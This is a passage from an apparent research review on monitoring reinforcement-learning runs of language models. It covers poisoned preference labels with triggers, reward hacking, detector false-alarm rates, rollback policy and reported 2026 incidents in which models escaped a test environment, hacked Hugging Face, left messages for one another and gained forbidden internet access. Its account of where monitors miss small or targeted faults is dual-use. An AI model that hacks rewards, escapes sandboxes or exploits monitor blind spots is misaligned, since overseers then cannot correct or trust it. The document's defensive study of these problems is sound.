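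The 97% is an upper limit, because in that test the researchers put the ratings directly into the training data. The evidence from Entezami and Naseh is also fairly weak, since it rests on plots of reward distributions for models with fewer than a billion parameters.

Poisoning without a trigger requires altering much more of the data. Pathmanathan and colleagues had to alter as much as 25% of the pairs, which they consider impractical. With a trigger, 0.5% was enough under DPO, while earlier work on PPO had needed at least 4%. A bigger dataset may not protect against poisoning, since Guo and colleagues found that the effect depended on the number of altered items, not their share of the data.

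One filter discarded the 10% of pairs with the highest loss, on the theory that false labels are hard to learn, but it missed most of the altered pairs. Another discarded low-loss pairs and caught 60% of one type of altered pair but few of the others. The filters failed because honest labellers disagree so often that a reversed label doesn't stand out.

### Why averages miss a targeted fault

If a fault shifts the reward by d in a fraction e of rollouts, the mean reward moves by only e × d.

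Suppose each step has 4,096 rollouts, 16 for each of 256 prompts, and the mean reward varies between steps with a standard deviation of 0.02. Four of the prompts, or 1/64 of the batch, are medical questions, and a fault lowers their rewards by 0.5. The overall mean falls by 0.5/64, or about 0.008. That is 0.39 standard deviations, which is too small to notice on a graph.

A chart of the medical questions alone shows the full drop of 0.5. An average over 4 prompts is √64 = 8 times as noisy as an average over 256, so its standard deviation is about 0.16, and the drop is 3.1 standard deviations. In general, charting the affected group separately makes the shift 1/√e times as large relative to the noise, where e is the group's share of the prompts.

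A team that doesn't know which topic to watch needs a chart for every topic. With 64 equal topics and a cumulative sum on each (k = 0.5, h = 5, and an ARL0 of 465 checks), a false alarm would occur about every 7 checks. Raising h to about 9.1 returns the combined rate to one false alarm in 465 checks and increases the average delay on the medical chart only from about 2.5 checks to 4. The harder part is labeling every prompt by topic and maintaining 64 baselines, each of which moves as the policy learns.

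The groups also have to match the fault. In the experiment by Entezami and Naseh, grouping by topic would probably have worked. If hate speech made up a quarter of the test pairs and the damage stayed within that topic, an overall loss of 2 points in accuracy would be a loss of 8 points there. But topic charts won't reveal a trigger that can appear in any conversation. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* considers a case where only 2% of simulated users are vulnerable to manipulation. An average over all users would shrink any effect on that group fiftyfold, and the topic of a conversation might not identify the vulnerable users. Charts by user, labeller or data source can help with such faults, but each new grouping adds more charts and false alarms.

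### What a quiet chart leaves open

If a lasting shift is smaller than a cumulative sum's allowance k, the sum goes down on average, and only a chance streak can carry it over the alarm threshold. The overall shift of 0.39 in the medical example is below the usual allowance of 0.5.

The table gives approximate figures for a two-sided cumulative sum with k = 0.5 and h = 5.

| Lasting shift (standard deviations) | Average checks before an alarm | Chance of no alarm in 100 checks |
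|---|---|---|
| 0 | 465 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 350 | 75% |
| 0.25 | 139 | 49% |
| 0.39 | 63 | 20% |
| 1 | 10 | Under 0.1% |

One hundred checks without an alarm practically rule out a lasting shift of one standard deviation in mean reward, but they are almost as likely with a shift of 0.1 standard deviations as with no shift. If the standard deviation is 0.02, the smaller shift changes mean reward by 0.002, which is the effect of a fault that turns 0 into 1 for one rollout in 500. A detector can therefore put an upper limit on the size of a lasting undetected bias, but it can't show that there is none.

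Engineers can lower that limit by choosing a smaller allowance. With k = 0.1 and h raised to about 14.5, ARL0 stays the same, and the average delay for a shift of 0.2 standard deviations drops from about 190 checks to about 110. But any baseline error larger than 0.1 standard deviations will then also eventually trigger an alarm. A baseline averaged over 100 observations typically has an error of that size, even if the policy isn't learning.

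### Weak influences over a long run

In its review of OpenAI's accidental exposure of reasoning to graders, Redwood Research argues that whether such a small bias matters depends partly on how long training continues. OpenAI found that graders with and without access to the reasoning agreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly. Redwood thinks the two graders without access might disagree 3% of the time, so the comparison could have missed an extra 1% of disagreement caused by the reasoning.

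For GPT-5.4 Thinking, 1% of the 1.5% of rollouts affected is 0.015% of the training. Redwood guesses that the run might have contained ten trillion tokens, so up to 1.5 billion could have been affected. Redwood thinks even this small fraction plausibly exceeds the amount of reinforcement learning in almost all the research on how quickly such training makes reasoning less informative.

Redwood would have liked OpenAI to publish a direct measure of the influence:

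influence = average difference between the two graders' rewards / standard deviation of reward during training

The spread of the score differences is more informative than their average. If access to the reasoning raised every score by the same amount, the difference would cancel when GRPO computes advantages. If it raised some scores and lowered others, the signed average could be zero even though training was affected. Redwood assumes that if the spread of the differences is 10⁻⁴ of the reward's total spread, training on N rollouts changes the reasoning about as much as training on 10⁻⁴ × N rollouts in which the reasoning alone determines the reward.

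Under linear scaling, a run of 10 million rollouts (about 2,400 steps of 4,096) with an influence of 0.01 is equivalent to training on the unwanted feature alone for 100,000 rollouts (about 24 steps). An auditor who estimates the correlation between that feature and the reward from 10,000 rollouts has a standard error of 0.01, so they can't reliably distinguish the influence from chance. A run ten times as long would do ten times the damage, but the same audit would be no more sensitive. As in an input-change test, scoring the same rollouts with both graders would be much more sensitive.

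Redwood says that simple policy-gradient methods with small learning rates should produce linear scaling, and that it knows of no strong evidence against this. But the effect can't grow indefinitely if the run has a KL penalty. In the ideal solution with penalty coefficient β, a reward difference d changes the odds between two responses by a factor of e^(d/β), however long training lasts. For d = 0.001 and β = 0.05, the odds change by about 2%. Many recent runs have no KL penalty.

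The effect in OpenAI's models was probably small. OpenAI found no easily measured change in the graders' scores, and when it repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, its measure of how much the reasoning reveals was unaffected. It also ran experiments that deliberately rewarded or penalised features of the reasoning, and several properties of the reasoning did not change. All but one of these experiments affected more samples than the accident did in any released model. Redwood finds this compelling for the properties tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but rare statements about misaligned goals might respond differently. It says the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. The argument about scale shows only that a tiny influence could matter.

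### Defences that don't depend on seeing a change

Developers can record who gave each label, when, and with which tool. Fu and colleagues note that model owners usually lack this history because they rely on human annotators or other companies' models. A checksum, a short code that changes if the data does, would expose the attack that Entezami and Naseh studied, in which the training platform alters a customer's data. The check would have to run somewhere the platform couldn't tamper with it. Label records can't show whether a label is honest, but once developers find a bad source, they can use the records to remove everything it supplied and retrain.

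Taking the median score from several graders limits the harm that one corrupted grader can do. If three graders give scores of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, the mean is 0.53 and the median is 0.4. If the first two are sound, the median stays between their scores whatever the third returns. Using three graders triples the grading work, and the method fails if all three learned from the same poisoned preferences, so they need separate training data.

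Capping each source's influence takes less work. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and no source determines more than 1% of them, one source can move the mean by at most 0.01. In the study by Hillel and colleagues, a user taught a model about an invented animal. An overall cap wouldn't prevent this because nobody else rates answers about that animal, so the cap has to apply within each topic too. Developers can also restrict a whole type of feedback. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a production chat system, reports that users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. After a failed experiment, the team stopped using predicted approval as a direct reward and kept it only as an extra score for ranking candidate responses.

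*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) presents a method that limits the influence of individual preference pairs. One version assumes that at most K labels were reversed and drops the K pairs whose reversal would change the training update most, without trying to identify the altered ones. The paper proves a bound on the remaining error for a simplified class of policies. The bound includes the error from discarding good data, and its explicit form is never smaller than the largest change that K reversals could cause in an undefended update, so the proof alone is not a reason to use the method. In the paper's experiments, dropping pairs helped most when the reversals were concentrated on high-impact pairs.

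Random audits have the strongest theoretical support. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) compares a verifier that accepts some wrong answers with a case in which all the accepted answers are correct. The prompts, responses, rewards and gradients are the same in both cases, so a monitor that uses only these has a detection rate equal to its false-alarm rate. A useful monitor needs outside information about which answers are correct, which a person or a capable model reading the answers may have.

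Moya and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model to replace digits according to rules, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers but only 2.2% were correct. When they audited a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training, 95.2% were correct. However, the task was easy, the audits were perfectly reliable, there were many wrong answers to find, and the flaw was not a deliberate attack. Auditing a quarter of accepted answers by hand would be impossible in a large run.

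An attacker can't predict which items a random audit will select, but the auditor still has to recognise a bad one. Guo and colleagues altered 2% of the tasks in their experiments, so a random sample of 150 would have a 95% chance of including at least one altered task. Those tasks needed long instructions, which the researchers acknowledge makes them easier to detect. Reversed labels are harder to detect. If 0.5% of labels are reversed, a sample of 600 contains about three, and each looks like an ordinary disagreement.

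Records of who supplied each label make such an audit much more powerful. If honest labellers disagree with a trusted rater on 30% of pairs, a labeller who disagrees on 60 of 100 audited pairs is 6.5 standard deviations above the expected count, even if no single label looks suspicious. An attacker could avoid this by spreading the false labels over many accounts, so that each account's disagreement rate stays close to 30%.

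## Detection rates, false alarms and the decision to stop

A monitoring system can fail by missing faults or by raising so many false alarms that engineers ignore them. Zhang and colleagues measured misses far better than false alarms, because their reinforcement fine-tuning benchmark, RFT-FaultBench (May 2026), has 768 training runs with an injected fault and only 11 normal runs. Every run trained a language model on an arithmetic-style reasoning task.

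The 16 fault types belong to five families: reward, text generation, optimisation, credit assignment (working out which actions earned a reward), and tools or environment. Each type has 20 runs in an easy setting and 28 in a hard setting, where the fault leaves fainter traces. The injection software could weaken a fault, switch it on and off, phase it in gradually or delay its start.

The RFT-FM detector learns from normal runs how reward, KL divergence, entropy, returns and generated text usually develop. It then measures how far a new run departs from that profile, combines the departures into one severity score, and flags the run if the score passes a threshold. The table also gives results for TranAD, a general neural-network detector for time series. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

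| | Easy faults | Hard faults |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 99.60% | 99.62% |
| Recall | 78.75% | 58.71% |
| F1 | 87.96% | 73.88% |
| Recall on reward faults | 81.67% | 63.10% |
| TranAD's recall on reward faults | 90.00% | 63.10% |
| Recall without the profile of normal runs | 11.87% | 1.12% |

RFT-FM, the specialised detector, missed 11 of the 60 easy reward faults and 31 of the 84 hard ones. TranAD missed 6 easy and 31 hard ones and raised no false alarms, so RFT-FM has no advantage on reward faults, which matter most here. Averaged over all five fault families, TranAD has the higher F1 on easy faults (86.55% against 80.66%) and RFT-FM is slightly ahead on hard ones. Of two simpler outlier detectors, Isolation Forest found one of the hard reward faults and Local Outlier Factor found none.

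The last row is the most useful result for designing a monitor. Without healthy runs for comparison, RFT-FM missed almost everything. This supports using completed runs as a baseline, at least when their settings match the new run's, as they did here.

### Only eleven normal runs

The precision figures are high partly because nearly all the runs were faulty. A detector that flagged every run in the easy set would have a precision of 320/331, or 96.7%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 98.3%, well above RFT-FM's F1 of 87.96%.

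RFT-FM's recall of 78.75% means it flagged 252 of the 320 easy faults. Its precision of 99.60% (252/253) implies one false alarm among the 11 normal runs. That is a false alarm rate of 9%, but with so few runs the 95% confidence interval is 0.2% to 41%. The hard-set figures also imply one false alarm, probably on the same normal runs, so they add little evidence about this rate.

The detector also made one decision per run, using 20 steps of data. A run of 5,000 steps contains 250 windows of 20 steps, so a 9% false-alarm rate per window would produce about 23 false alarms. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many steps after a fault began the detector could have raised an alarm.

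The recall figures also leave out some reward faults. The benchmark included spikes, collapses and reward hacking, but not inversion or poisoning confined to one topic. After each run, a program checked the logs for the expected signs of the fault, and the benchmark kept only the runs that passed. This check would have excluded any fault that left the logs looking healthy, so recall on silent corruption is probably lower than the reported figures.

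### Tests on other reward faults

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors could find when hacking began. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on scores from a language-model judge and added 0.5 to the score whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as praising itself. Because they recorded the original score separately, they could see when the policy started to exploit the bonus, which it did in six of eight runs.

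Their detector is a language-model agent with data-analysis tools. It is given the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, but not the bonus. It compares early and late responses, guesses what the policy is exploiting, then narrows down the step where the exploitation began. The best version's estimate was within 16 steps of the reference onset in five runs and 82 steps late in the sixth. Two simpler monitors that judged each step in isolation found nothing in three of the six runs.

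The agent searched logs that already contained the hacking, so these results measure how well it can investigate a fault, not how quickly it would raise an alarm. All six runs contained hacking, so they can't be used to measure a false-alarm rate either. Accurately identifying the step where the hacking began is still valuable because engineers then know which checkpoint to return to.

Gou and Lu ran a larger test on simulated control tasks, with no language models. They altered the data passing between the environment and the trainer, for instance by setting rewards to zero, repeating the previous reward or swapping rewards between environments. When a fault affected no more than a tenth of the values, a minimum-improvement threshold on the learning curve caught at most one faulty run in ten. Comparing a run's final return with those of ten fault-free runs caught at most 21% of faulty runs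 and raised one false alarm in 40 fault-free runs. When every reward was set to zero, the logged return was 0, which is the best possible score on two of the tasks. On one of these, a pendulum task, the policies' actual returns were between −1,196 and −1,639.

A step ledger did much better. It consists of two records, one on each side of the boundary, which a program compares step by step. It caught all 585 faulty runs in which Gou and Lu used it, found no difference in the runs without a boundary fault, and added a median of 3% to training time on the pendulum task. Perfect detection is close to guaranteed, because Gou and Lu define a boundary fault as a difference between the two records. The ledger can't detect when the grader itself calculates the wrong score. Gou and Lu compared the records only after training, though the method also allows comparison during training.

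None of these tests gives the false-alarm rate per step of a language-model run, so an engineer has to work it out from the number of charts and their limits.

### Forty charts and 5,000 steps

One Shewhart chart with an ARL0 of 370 checks, checked at every step, raises about 13 false alarms in 5,000 steps. A run with many environments might have 40 charts, which together raise about 540 false alarms, or an average of one every nine steps. Correlation between the charts doesn't change this average, but the alarms tend to occur together, so there are fewer separate interruptions.

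Raising the limits reduces false alarms. To get one false alarm per run from 40 charts, each chart needs an ARL0 of 200,000. This requires moving a Shewhart chart's limits from ±3 to ±4.56 standard deviations, or raising the threshold h of a cumulative sum with k = 0.5 from 5 to about 11.

False-discovery control sets the limits according to how many signals look abnormal at once. In the standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the engineer converts each reading to a p-value, the probability of a reading at least that extreme in a healthy run. The engineer then ranks the 40 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank i whose p-value is at most i·α/40, and flags every signal up to that rank. If the signals are independent, the expected share of flags that are false is at most α.

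This guarantee still allows many false alarms in a long run. Every flag at a healthy step is false, so α = 10% produces false alarms at one healthy step in ten, or about 500 steps in the run. Limiting them to one step per run requires α = 0.0002. A fault that affects a single signal then has to push it past the same ±4.56 limit as before, with the same delay. The procedure helps when a fault moves many signals together. If ten are abnormal, each has to pass only ±4.06.

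Another option is to keep sensitive charts but require a second signal to confirm each alarm. For example, each alarm could trigger a set of known-answer probes, which takes one more step. If the probes wrongly confirm 1% of false alarms, they remove the other 99%. The second signal has to be independent of the first. An unusually hard batch could move both mean reward and the share of zero-spread groups, so one is poor confirmation of the other.

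The table shows approximate figures for a fault that shifts one of the 40 signals. In the rows with confirmation, the delay assumes that the probes catch the fault the first time.

| Alarm rule | False alarms in 5,000 steps | Delay for a shift of 1 standard deviation | Delay for a shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart, ±3 | 540 | 44 steps | 2 steps |
| Shewhart, ±4.56 | 1 | 5,500 steps | 17 steps |
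| Cumulative sum, h = 5 | 430 | 10 steps | 3 steps |
| Cumulative sum, h = 11 | 1 | 22 steps | 5 steps |
| Cumulative sum, h = 5, with confirmation | 4 | 11 steps | 4 steps |
| Cumulative sum, h = 11, with confirmation | 0.01 | 23 steps | 6 steps |

Raising the limits makes the Shewhart chart useless for small shifts, because the average delay is longer than the run. The cumulative sum achieves the same reduction in false alarms with only 12 more steps of delay.

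### Why most alarms are false

Even one false alarm per run may be too many if real faults are rare. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is real. In terms of counts per run, it is

P(real | alarm) = r·d / (r·d + f)

Here r is the expected number of faults in a run, d is the share of faults that the charts detect, and f is the number of false alarms.

Suppose one run in five develops a fault and the charts detect 80% of faults. In 100 runs, they detect 16 faults. If they also raise 540 false alarms per run, or 54,000 in total, only about one alarm in 3,400 is real. If they raise one false alarm per run, 16 of 116 alarms are real, or 14%. Suppose each of those 116 alarms then triggers probes that confirm 90% of real alarms and 1% of false ones. The probes confirm about 14 real alarms and one false one, so a confirmed alarm is 94% likely to be real.

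Confirmation alone doesn't achieve this. If the initial alarms came from the sensitive cumulative sums, the same probes would confirm about 430 false alarms along with the 14 real ones, so 97% of confirmed alarms would still be false. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms learn to dismiss them, which may partly explain why Anthropic's reviewers dismissed some correct flags.

Little is known about RFT-FM's precision outside its benchmark. By the same rule, if 5% of runs were faulty, a recall of 78.75% and a false-alarm rate of 9% would make 31% of its flags correct. That share ranges from 9% to 95% across the confidence interval for the false-alarm rate.

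A real example of this problem appears in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), which optimises prompts instead of a model's weights. A monitor flagged prompts that spelled out a hack, and the researchers then measured whether those prompts really caused hacking. In three settings its precision was 94% or 95%. But its false-positive rate was 4% in one, 5% in another and 54% in the third. Precision was high in the third setting only because more than 90% of the prompts there caused hacking. If 1% had done so, the same monitor's precision would have been below 2%. (Many of these false positives were prompts that did ask for a hack but didn't reliably get one, so the monitor had read them correctly.)

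Balanced test sets cause a milder version of the problem. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) tested two monitors on 278 responses that contained hacking and 275 that didn't. Both still caught nearly all the hacking, with few false alarms, after being used to shape the reward during training. This is encouraging, but about half the responses were hacks. If 1% of the rollouts in a batch are hacks, and a monitor catches all of them but wrongly flags 2% of the rest, about two thirds of its flags are false alarms.

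### When an automatic stop is worth it

An engineer who gets an alarm can stop the run at once or let it continue while an automatic check re-scores some rollouts. To compare the two, measure every cost in training steps:

- q is the probability that the alarm is real.
- P is the cost of a needless pause.
- B is the cost of each step of training on bad reward.
- w is the number of steps that the run completes during the check.

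Stopping wastes P if the alarm is false, and continuing wastes B·w if it is real. The expected costs are

stop at once: (1 − q)·P

continue and check: q·B·w

Continuing is therefore cheaper when

q < P / (P + B·w)

This leaves out the pause that a real fault requires, because both responses include it. It also leaves out the resources the check uses, which are usually small.

Suppose a step takes five minutes, a needless pause lasts two and a half hours, and the check takes two steps. Then P is 30 and w is 2.

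| Cost of a bad step (B) | Stop at once if the alarm is at least this likely to be real |
|---|---|
| 1 | 94% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 100 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 1.5% |

B is about 1 if the team can return to a clean checkpoint, because the team has to repeat each bad step once. B may be below 1 for random errors, since a policy still learns from rewards that are mostly right. Systematic errors tend to be worse. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites a study in which making half the training verifiers too permissive lowered the model's true capability by 7 points.

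B can be far higher than 1 if the damage spreads beyond the run. This could happen if other teams are already using the model, if its outputs are going into another model's training data, or if it can take dangerous actions while it trains.

The length of the check, w, matters as much as B. If the alarm goes off at night and nobody looks at it until morning, w might be 100 steps instead of 2, which lowers the threshold from 94% to 23% even with B = 1. Unattended runs therefore need an automatic stop more than supervised ones do. The GPT-2 sign error, for example, went unnoticed while the researchers slept.

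A needless stop also does less harm near the end of a run, when further training would add little. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) stopped training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model when a reward-hacking detector fired. With GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting model did better than both one trained without early stopping and one trained with a KL penalty.

### How far back to go

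A confirmed fault usually means returning to a checkpoint from before it began. If the team saves a checkpoint every s steps, the last clean one is on average s/2 steps older than the fault. The total loss is therefore

detection delay + w + s/2

Suppose the team saves a checkpoint every 100 steps and a fault starts at step 1,240. A cumulative sum raises an alarm 22 steps later, and the check takes two more steps. The team returns to step 1,200 and has to repeat 64 steps, including 40 that ran before the fault.

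Saving more often reduces this loss but takes time. If each save costs c steps, a run of N steps with R expected rollbacks loses N·c/s steps to saving and R·s/2 good steps to rollbacks. The total is smallest when

s = √(2·N·c / R)

For a run of N = 5,000 steps, if saving a checkpoint takes 5% as long as a step and there is one rollback in every two runs, the best spacing between checkpoints is about 32 steps.

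The clean checkpoint must also still exist when the team needs it. If the software keeps only the latest three checkpoints, 32 steps apart, the oldest is never more than 96 steps old. A fault that takes 100 steps to detect will have contaminated all three, and B is then much higher than 1. *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (2026) notes that faults in this kind of training often become visible only after the run has used a lot of computing power. It is therefore sensible to keep some much older checkpoints as well.

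An error in the estimated starting step can also lead to a rollback to the wrong checkpoint. In the run where Wang and colleagues' agent did worst, the reference onset was step 301 and the agent estimated step 383. With checkpoints every 32 steps, a rollback based on that estimate would go to step 352, when the policy was already exploiting the bonus. The last clean checkpoint was at step 288. The agent's estimate was not unreasonable, because hacking grew gradually in this run and other reasonable definitions put its start as late as step 443. Still, it is better to go back further than the estimate suggests, since a checkpoint that is too old wastes a few dozen steps, while one that is too recent leaves the fault in the model.

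### A graded response

The cost model suggests four responses, each for stronger evidence than the one before.

1. **Log.** Save the rollouts and rewards from around the alarm, and prevent the software from deleting old checkpoints. This costs almost nothing, so any alarm can trigger it.
2. **Re-score.** Send known-answer probes through the live pipeline and a sample of recent rollouts through a frozen copy of the grader. Training continues during the check.
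3. **Hold updates.** If the check confirms the alarm, stop changing the weights while people look for the cause. The policy can continue to generate rollouts, and the team can use some of them if the alarm proves false.
4. **Roll back.** Once engineers have found and repaired the fault, return to a checkpoint from before it began. Run the probes again before training resumes.

With the numbers above, a first alarm is 14% likely to be real, far below the 94% threshold for B = 1, so the right response is to log and re-score. Confirmation raises the probability to about 94%, just enough to justify a hold. Rolling back would still be premature, because the repeated steps will also be bad if the fault is still in the code.

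An immediate stop is better when B·w is large compared with P. This applies to an alarm about dangerous actions, an unattended run, and a run whose software is about to delete the last clean checkpoint. An immediate stop is also better when it loses very little training. Discarding one of 4,096 rollouts loses about 0.0002 steps, so it can be worthwhile even if most flags are false.

The model treats q as known, but in practice q is a rough guess. A rough guess is good enough when the two sides of the comparison differ by a factor of ten or more, as they often do.

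### The rules that laboratories adopted in 2026

The clearest published rules for pausing came after a security failure rather than a reward fault. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their restricted environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring that followed. Small classifiers examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to increasingly powerful automated investigators. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the inference it covers. OpenAI requires it for all reinforcement learning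 with tools on models at least as capable as its Sol model.

Under this graded response, the activity can continue during the check but pauses if there is no proof either way by the deadline. That default makes sense when a bad step could do extreme harm. For an ordinary reward fault, it would cause too many needless pauses unless the alarms were already fairly precise.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes OpenAI's pause as automatic, but in OpenAI's own account people make the decision. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems is the eventual goal. It also says that the current monitoring, had it been running, would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. Such early detection is easier in hindsight, because OpenAI had tuned its monitors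 to this kind of behaviour during the investigation.

A detector is also little use if its warning doesn't reach someone who can act on it. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages for one another and gaining forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't know how significant these findings were, and the evaluations resumed. OpenAI is now writing clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve its restart.

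Anthropic uses an immediate stop on a much smaller scale. In its evaluations, a classifier checks for attempts to escape the test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends that one task and alerts a person. Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks while it built a similar classifier for them. It modified this version to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade monitoring, but doesn't explain how.

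None of these rules covers a reward that is merely wrong. Anthropic's three-day rollback of Mythos Preview shows that a laboratory will discard work over a reward problem, but neither company has published a threshold for doing so.

### Can software repair the run?

RFT-FM also tries to repair the faults it finds. After it diagnoses the type of fault, the language model Qwen-Plus changes the training settings, and the run restarts or resumes. Zhang and colleagues counted a case as improved if the severity score fell.

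| Fault family | Cases improved | Median change in severity |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 40.00% | 63% worse |
| Text generation | 60.00% | 18% better |
| Optimisation | 26.67% | 27% worse |
| Credit assignment | 26.67% | 38% worse |
| Tools and environment | 73.33% | 13% better |
| All | 46.25% | 6% worse |

The percentages are consistent with a total of 80 cases, including 15 reward faults, six of which improved. Zhang and colleagues don't compare these results with reruns using the same settings, which could lower the score in about half of cases by chance. They call the results preliminary and the repairs unstable.

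Poor results on reward faults are to be expected, because changing the learning rate or the KL penalty can't correct a grader that returns the wrong score. A repair also depends on the diagnosis, and for reward faults diagnostic F1 falls from 95.67% in the easy setting to 52.59% in the hard one. On this evidence, software should be allowed to log, re-score and perhaps hold updates, but a person should approve any change to the settings.

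### Predicting reward hacking before the run

A team may be able to predict when reward hacking will become widespread. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) predict the first step at which at least half of all rollouts contain hacking. They built a dataset of 325 training runs on programming problems, which took about 9,000 GPU-hours. In most of the runs, the policy could earn full reward by writing its own test function, which the grader then ran. In the rest, it could write code that returned the right outputs only for the examples in the prompt.

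SimHack doesn't simulate the language model itself. For each training problem, it keeps the probabilities of three outcomes: a correct answer, a hack, or anything else. It then repeats three steps:

1. Choose the problems that the planned run would use next, and draw outcomes at random from their current probabilities.
2. Calculate rewards and advantages for those outcomes, much as GRPO would.
3. Update the probabilities for all the problems, including those not drawn, because learning to hack one problem can make the policy more likely to hack others.

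The update works on log-odds. In simplified form, it is

Δ_new = Δ + η(A·Δ + b)

Δ is the change in log-odds since the start of training, and η scales with the learning rate. A and b depend on the outcomes just drawn, and SimHack estimates this dependence from real runs. Hacking can go from uncommon to dominant quickly. Suppose a problem starts with a 20% chance of a correct answer, a 2% chance of a hack and a 78% chance of anything else. If only the log-odds of hacking change, an increase of 3 raises the chance of a hack to 29%, and an increase of 4 raises it to 53%.

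Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, then used it to predict when hacking would begin in a 4-billion-parameter version under eight training plans. The plans differed in problem order, number of rollouts per problem and learning rate. The predicted median onset differed from the actual one by 11.3% on average, and SimHack ranked the plans by risk with a correlation of 0.85.

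One of the eight plans has an error of exactly zero, probably because neither the real nor the simulated runs typically reached 50% hacking before they ended. Excluding that plan, the average error is 12.9%. For comparison, the median of five real runs differed from the median of five others under the same plan by 23.5% on average. The onset of hacking therefore varies a lot by chance, so one run is a poor guide to when hacking will start in the next.

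The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, and a single run of the larger model took about 49, so SimHack uses less compute once a team compares more than a few plans. Deng and colleagues used it to choose four new problem orders. In real training, hacking became dominant 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four standard ones. Putting easy problems first, a common practice, tended to make hacking happen sooner, as did generating more rollouts per problem.

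An engineer could also use a prediction like this to check more often and accept weaker evidence as the expected onset approaches, since q is higher then. The extra checks would have to start well before the predicted step, because a 50% hacking rate is far too late for an alarm. SimHack also needs reference runs on the same set of problems in which a detector has already labelled the hacks. It can't predict a hack that nobody knows how to detect, or an error that an engineer introduces halfway through the run.
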